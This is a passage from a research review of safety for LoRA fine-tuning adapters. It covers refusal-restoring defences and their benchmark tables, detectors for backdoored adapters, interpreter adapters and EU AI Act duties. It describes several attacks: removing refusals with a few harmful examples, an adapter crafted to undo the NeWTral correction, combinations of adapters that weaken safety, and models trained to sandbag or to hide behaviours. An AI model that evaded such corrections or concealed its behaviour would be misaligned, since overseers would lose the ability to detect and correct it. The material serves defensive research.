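For each LoRA matrix, a small router sets a weight *g* between 0 and 1 that blends a careful translator with an aggressive one. The careful translator makes small changes and preserves the adapter's expertise. The aggressive one makes large changes that leave adapters from different fields nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.09 for adapters that had real safety training. Because the aggressive translator gains safety partly by overwriting the adapter's expertise, the router gives it more weight only where a matrix seems to need a large correction.

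Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, NeWTral reduced the success rate of harmful prompts from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for adapters trained on mixed data. However, the researchers started from pretrained models without safety training, so NeWTral added refusals that the base models never had. They did not test whether NeWTral can preserve the refusals of a chat model.

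### Safety and task performance together

The table gives each result as plain LoRA → LoRA with the defence. The task scores measure overlap with reference summaries for Hsu and Ao, instructions followed for Marchenko Breneur, and similarity to the uncorrected adapter's answers for Arazzi. Only rows from the same group and model are directly comparable.

| Defence | Tested by | Task performance | Harmful requests answered or not refused (%) |
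|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word penalty | Bach and Tran | Prediction error 0.79 → 0.80 | 16.7 → 2.9 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 → 81.8 | 60.6 → 71.5 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | The same group, Gemma-3-4B | 84.4 → 84.4 | 48.9 → 49.2 |
| Safe LoRA | Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 → 8.8 |
| Safe LoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 → 80.9 | 60.6 → 62.1 |
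| Safe LoRA | The same group, Gemma-3-4B | 84.4 → 85.1 | 48.9 → 4.0 |
| SPLoRA | Ao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.0 → 30.9 | 25.3 → 6.9 |
| SPLoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 → 81.2 | 60.6 → 52.3 |
| SPLoRA | The same group, Gemma-3-4B | 84.4 → 86.8 | 48.9 → 50.2 |
| CSULoRA | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 → 79.2 | 60.6 → 1.7 |
| CSULoRA | The same group, Gemma-3-4B | 84.4 → 85.8 | 48.9 → 1.4 |
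| CSULoRA | Arazzi and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | 68% similar | 54.1 → 43.6 |
| NeWTral | Arazzi and colleagues, seven pretrained models | 88% similar | 70 → 13 |

Most of these methods reduce task performance only slightly, but their effect on safety varies widely. At the same threshold, Safe LoRA almost fully restored Gemma-3-4B's refusals but did not restore Llama-3.2-3B's. Hsu and colleagues had adjusted the number of changed layers for each model, which probably explains part of the difference. A developer would therefore have to tune the method for each new model and test the result.

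CSULoRA avoids the threshold, but its near-perfect results did not hold in experiments by Arazzi and colleagues. They used adapters trained on ordinary professional data, whereas the training data in the original test included harmful examples. Training on harmful examples may produce a more distinctive change that is easier to remove. Each comparison also comes from a group proposing its own method, which it had more reason to tune carefully than the rival methods.

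Mixing in enough safety examples is still the best-supported choice for a developer who controls the training and has suitable data. In tests by Arazzi and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded least often with this method, and it preserved the adapter's answers about as well as NeWTral did.

### Safety as a module of its own

A developer can also train safety separately and then combine it with other skills. Shin and Hwang (2026) did this in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* because most safety data is in English. They trained one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then built a combined model for each language by choosing layers from the safety copy and that language's copy.

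The combined model takes each layer from the copy in which that layer accounts for a larger share of the total relative change from training. For example, if a layer accounts for 4% of the change from safety training but only 3% of the change from language training, the combined model uses the safety copy's version. If the two shares differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, it averages the two versions. A finer variant chooses separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

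With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language copies gave unsafe answers to 37.8% of harmful prompts on average, according to the safety classifier Qwen3Guard. Layer swapping reduced this to 18.7%, compared with 26.0% for one model trained on both kinds of data. Scores on three general tests changed by less than two points.

However, the language training had produced few gains that swapping could undo. The language copies scored lower than the original model on the general-knowledge and mathematics tests. The safety copy, which had no extra language training, was the safest of all at 16.0% and only slightly worse on the general tests. A stricter test would use language training that clearly improves the model.

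The method also failed for Qwen3-8B in Swahili, where the unsafe rate rose from 27.9% to 29.9%. That comparison is uncertain, because Qwen3Guard agreed with human judges on only 70% of the Swahili answers they checked. The other automatic judge agreed on 64% and put the unsafe rate above 70%.

Adding safety as one fixed set of weight changes can lower task performance by more than the adapter raised it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried this with RESTA, which adds a safety task vector to the fine-tuned model. Llama-3.2-3B then refused all but 5.2% of harmful requests, but its task score fell to 66.5%, below the original model's 73.6%.

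A developer could instead put the safety training in a LoRA module. This is attractive for a reasoning model because the weights from its reasoning training stay frozen, and a low-rank change has less room to disturb the model's reasoning. The developer would still have to test both refusals and reasoning with the module switched on.

A separate safety module makes upgrades easier. If a provider with 100 customer adapters discovers a new kind of attack, it could train one new safety module instead of retraining all 100 adapters. It would still have to test the new module with each adapter for interference.

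A safety module that a provider can swap can also be left out. On the provider's own server, the most likely cause is an error, such as a routing rule that loads a customer's adapter without the safety module. In an open release, a user can choose not to load the module, and could delete BAR's safety expert just as easily. Ordinary safety training isn't hard to remove either, since Hsu and colleagues removed it from Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples. But that takes a deliberate training run, while a module can be left out by accident.

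Providers can reduce this risk by giving the base ordinary safety training and using the module only to strengthen it. They can also merge the module into the base before release, so that users can't leave it out, and keep a separate copy for later upgrades. Users could still remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The exception is NeWTral, which also tested larger models, and its results did not improve consistently with size. Averaged over three judges, harmful prompts succeeded 7% of the time on the corrected Llama-3.1-8B and 21% on the 70-billion-weight version. The two Gemma models did about equally well.

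The harm tests are also crude. Ao and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so an answer that said "Hello!" and then gave harmful instructions would count as safe. It is also uncertain how unsafe models become before any correction. After plain LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests in Hsu and colleagues' tests and 25.2% in Ao and colleagues' tests, although both groups used keyword lists.

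Few of the studies test prompts designed to get past a defence. Arazzi and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a request to get the model to comply. It succeeded on 28% of requests with the corrected models and 72% with the uncorrected ones.

Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA all need a version of the model without safety training. Many open models come with one, but outsiders have no such reference if the developer releases only the finished chat model. Hsu and colleagues found that they could make a substitute by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples. When the reference is a real base model, *V* also contains everything else the model learned in post-training, including how to hold a conversation, so the "safe subspace" is not specific to safety. Applying NeWTral requires no reference model, but its publisher has to train a new translator for every base model, using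 many pairs of adapters.

All the training-time defences work only if whoever trains the module uses them. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can impose them, or correct every adapter before deploying it, without the customer's consent. With open weights, a user who wants the harmful version can skip the correction.

Even a mandatory correction can fail against someone who knows how it works. Arazzi and colleagues took the role of a publisher who has a copy of NeWTral and adjusts an adapter so that the translation turns it back into the unsafe version. After correction, the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions. Without this attack, correction reduced the figure from 82.5% to 2.5%.

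To cancel the correction, the publisher had to move the weights in nearly the opposite direction (average cosine −0.78), whereas honest retraining with safety data moved them in the same direction as the correction (+0.53). A host with an earlier version of the adapter to compare could look for this difference. However, Arazzi and colleagues did not build a detector, and an attacker who knew about one could try to evade it too.

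## Who can check an adapted model, and what can they see?

A company that hosts fine-tuning can see the most, because it has the base model, the module and usually the training data. Someone who downloads a separate module for an open base model can inspect its weights and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can see only its answers. In the European Union, hardly anyone who trains an adapter takes on the legal duties of a model provider.

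### A test of the base covers only the base

A running module changes what the model computes, so a safety evaluation of the base doesn't apply to any adapted version. The developer has to evaluate each version separately, and again whenever the module or the base changes.

The number of versions grows quickly when modules can run together. Twenty modules make

$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

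pairs. If any number of them can run at once, each is either on or off, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, including the base alone. At an hour per evaluation, the pairs would take eight days and the full set about 120 years. Replacing one module would make half of those million results out of date.

Testing each module alone is not enough, because modules that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose that, on the invented refusal score from earlier, the base contributes +2.0 for a harmful request and two modules each contribute −1.2. With either module alone, the score is +0.8 and the model refuses, but with both it falls to −0.4 and the model answers.

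Such losses occur in real models. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that particular combinations of adapters weakened safety even though each adapter was harmless alone. But earlier work cited in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that combining modules can also make a model safer. BAR's safety score barely changed when Morrison and colleagues combined its experts. None of these results shows how often combining ordinary modules weakens safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* also argues against testing merged models with a fixed list of harmful prompts, and instead uses attacks that adapt to the model.

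A provider can keep the number of evaluations manageable by limiting which combinations of modules its server accepts. If the server accepts only one module at a time, 20 modules and the base require 21 evaluations. Allowing pairs as well raises the total to 211. Nobody can enforce such a limit on people who run the modules on their own computers.

### Checking a downloaded module

A shared adapter can give a model behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal, so the recipient has reason to check where the file came from as well as what it does.

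A provenance record helps with the first check. It should name the exact version of the base, the training data and settings, any earlier module the trainer built on, and the tests the trainer ran. A digital signature lets the recipient confirm that the file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the module is safe, because a careless or dishonest publisher can sign a file too. A signature on the module also doesn't cover the base, so the record should include a fingerprint of the base file.

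For the second check, the recipient can run the same prompts with the module on and off. If all other settings are the same, any consistent difference comes from the module. The prompts should include harmful requests and realistic examples of the module's task, since some misbehaviour appears only on prompts that resemble the training data.

Rare behaviour is hard to find by testing a model on random prompts. If the behaviour appears on a share *p* of the prompts that a tester might choose, the probability that *n* random prompts all fail to trigger it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding nothing. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

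Comparing the base and adapted models' raw token scores reveals more than comparing their answers, because training can raise a token's score without making the model choose it. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these score differences to find tokens related to the purpose of the fine-tuning, and it found them even when the relevant training examples were hidden among normal-looking data. When a model had trained on two topics, the method could separate them.

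### Classifiers that read the weights

A recipient can also examine the module's weights without running the model. One difficulty is that different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce exactly the same change. For any invertible *r* by *r* matrix *M*,

$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

Different pairs of matrices *B* and *A* can have the same product. The simplest example is doubling every entry of *B* and halving every entry of *A*. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore first converts each adapter to a standard form. A transformer then takes this form as input and predicts the adapter's attributes and performance.

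Other researchers train classifiers to recognise adapters that have been tampered with to add hidden behaviour. *PEFTGuard* (2024) correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters in tests on Llama-2-7B. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, it also worked on kinds of tampering and adapter ranks that were not in its training data.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a much simpler classifier. They took an adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one late layer and computed five statistics for each. One is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3. This ratio tended to be higher in tampered adapters. The other four statistics measure the largest singular value, the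 overall size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how extreme the largest entries are.

For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the classifier on a calibration set of 500 adapters and tested it on 100 new ones, half of them tampered. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. But both forms of tampering and all four harmless datasets in the test had also been in the calibration set. The most informative statistic differed between families, so each new family needs its own labelled collection of adapters. The researchers also assumed an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector.

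Testing a detector on 50 harmless adapters per family is not enough to rule out a damaging rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of harmless adapters would flag none of the 50 about one time in 20. Suppose a public library has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them tampered, and a detector finds every tampered one but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 100 tampered adapters and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten warnings would be false.

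*Z-PEFT* (2026) sets harder tests for such detectors. It uses a collection of 13,300 adapters and leaves whole kinds of tampering, or particular adapter ranks, out of the detectors' training data. This is closer to what a library faces when it receives files from strangers.

Weight checks are fast enough to run on every upload. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes one that takes under a second on an ordinary processor for an adapter on a 1.5-billion-weight model. It produces a single number that can be used to flag an adapter as unusual but not to find out why, so someone still has to investigate with prompts. Checking a folded model also requires the original base.

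### Traces in the activations

Narrow training also changes how a model processes text that has nothing to do with its new task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

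$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\,adapted}_{i,j} - h^{\,original}_{i,j}\right)$$

They then translated these average differences into tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". They also added the differences to the model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

To measure how informative this was, they gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Another model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. For most kinds of model, a grade of 2 meant the description had roughly the right subject, and higher grades required details.

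| What GPT-5 had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results and no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The method works without a separate module, so an auditor can use it on a folded or fully fine-tuned model as long as they also have the original. In a smaller test, comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained version worked about as well as comparing it with the chat model it was fine-tuned from.

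The traces fade when training is less narrow. After the researchers mixed in an equal amount of web text, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2, and broad chat training left almost no trace. Many real modules are trained on mixed data, so finding no trace is weak evidence that a module is harmless. All 33 models had a narrow objective to find, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 91%.

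Harmful training can also be harder to detect in small adapters. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful training data in a model's activations. Its detector is scored by how often it ranks a contaminated model above a clean one. The score was 0.82 to 0.86 for rank-4 adapters, compared with at least 0.95 in two other tests with disguised contamination. The paper argues that such a small adapter also has less capacity for harm, but this is doubtful because Turner and colleagues caused broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter.

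*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained network to describe activation differences in words. The network could name the secret word that most of the test models had learned to conceal, without those models writing any text. It is not yet known whether this works for other kinds of fine-tuning.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

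An auditor would learn more from a module that could answer questions about itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to produce such answers in three steps:

1. They trained 4,760 rank-1 modules on one base. Each made the model refer to a known topic, but only after a particular code appeared in the prompt.
2. They trained one further adapter, the *interpreter*, on 4,660 of these modules. It ran together with each module in turn, and training rewarded the model for naming that module's topic when asked what it had trained on.
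3. They applied the finished interpreter to the 100 modules it had never seen.

If Δ<sub>i</sub> is a module's change to the base *M*, *q* is the question and *y*<sub>i</sub> the right answer, training looks for the interpreter *A* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(M + \Delta_i + A;\; q,\; y_i)$$

The answers were good for the kinds of module an interpreter had been trained on and useless for other kinds. Goel and colleagues trained a second interpreter on modules that had learned invented news stories, then tested each interpreter on the other's kind of module. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on a scale of 1 to 5.

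| Interpreter | Modules with hidden topics | Modules with news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The researchers also trained an interpreter to report the code that switched on the behaviour. It got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. An auditor could therefore learn that a module has a hidden topic without learning when it appears.

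More varied training helps interpreters. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built nearly 700 modified models in eight categories, mostly from Llama-3.3-70B, and trained their main interpreter on six of the categories. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that had been trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator using the interpreter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct. The interpreter also helped expose seven of nine models that had been covertly trained to comply with harmful requests, though not on every attempt.

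Unfamiliar behaviour is still much harder to describe. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, the interpreter correctly described 64% of new behaviours from the categories it had trained on, but only about 10% on AuditBench. The method also reveals less about the base than about the module. Its success rate was 8% to 10% for behaviour that was already in the base when interpreter training began, and 22% to 26% for behaviour that a module added later.

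The interpreter's other weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tested for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The interpreter flagged some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that did it and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. When applied to the unmodified base, it often produced false reports of behaviours from its training set. Its reports can suggest what to investigate, but they can't establish whether a module has a given behaviour.

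*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this approach to behaviour that was not deliberately implanted, which matters because ordinary modules usually weaken refusals by accident. *WaXup* (2026) suggests that even a proprietary interpreter could certify openly released models. At these error rates, such a certificate would mean little, and outsiders could not check how its issuer reached the verdict.

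### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and places it on the market. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to the April 2026 version of the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

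Even then, the duties mostly cover the change. The modifier has to document what it altered and what new data it used, but not the whole model. The exception is a model with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of such a model has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

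Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The test applies only to downstream companies. Another law firm, Orrick, points out in *EU Commission* (2025) that the original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, so the provider's existing duties continue.

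The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is scheduled to start enforcing them, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

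An ordinary adapter falls far below the line. Training takes about six operations per weight and token: one multiplication and one addition in each of the three calculations that full fine-tuning needs. For a model with 8 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

LoRA skips most of one of the three calculations, so it needs about four operations. The table shows the compute for adapting this model on 100 million tokens.

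| | Compute (FLOP) | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10²³ | – |
| One-third line | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times |
| LoRA | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 75,000 times |

To reach the threshold, the LoRA developer would need to train on 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as were used in pretraining. The Commission's draft set a lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, but that is still more than 900 times the compute used for this adapter.

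### Is compute the right test?

A compute test is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the compute before training begins, whereas a safety score depends on the judge and the questions. The high threshold also spares thousands of small companies from paperwork when they change a model's tone or format. Adding major new capabilities usually takes a lot of training.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Hsu and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to remove most of a model's refusals, and adding two modules together takes almost no compute. A relative threshold also rises with the original model's pretraining compute. If a model was pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could modify it using more than four times the pretraining compute of the 8-billion-weight model and still stay below the threshold.

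According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines also contain a test based on effects: whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assesses this case by case, and crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption. On that reading, a small but dangerous modification might still make the modifier a provider. The FAQ suggests otherwise. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and names the compute threshold as the circumstance. Under either reading, the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

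For most adapted models, the base provider's documents describe only the base, and the adapter's developer has no duty as a model provider to test the base and adapter together. A company that builds a product on the adapted model may have duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, but those depend on the product.

### What a host can screen

A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can check modules whether or not the law requires it. Microsoft described two checks in a March 2025 version of its Azure documentation. The service first scans the training data, and if it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories involved. After training, the service tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

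Checking the training data isn't enough, because harmless-looking data can still weaken a model's refusals. Some hosts also can't rely on that check because they often can't inspect their customers' data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* therefore considers scanning the finished model or adapter more practical.

Customers of such services may not learn why a job failed. On OpenAI's community forum, users posted in 2025 about rejected training files and jobs that failed because the model's outputs were unsafe. One said the fine-tuning service had rejected a file that passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that OpenAI was checking both data and models by standards that customers could not fully reproduce.

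OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide as of August 2026. New users can't join, existing users can train models for some more months, and finished models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

Developers who move to open weights lose the host's checks but gain access to the model itself. The table compares what different people can do.

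| Who | Inspect the change in weights | Compare with the original | Screen training data | Withdraw the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes | If the host can read it | Yes, on its own servers |
| Recipient of a separate module and its open base | Yes | Yes | Only if published | Only from their own use |
| Recipient of a folded model who has the original base | Yes, by subtraction | Yes | Only if published | Only from their own use |
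| Recipient of a folded model without the base | No | No | Only if published | Only from their own use |
| Outside researcher who can only send prompts | No | Only answers, if the host also offers the base | No | No |

When a company hosts a model, it has strong control over it, and everyone else depends on the company's tests. With open weights, any researcher can repeat the tests or try a new detector, but a researcher who finds a dangerous module can't remove the copies people have already downloaded and can only warn them.
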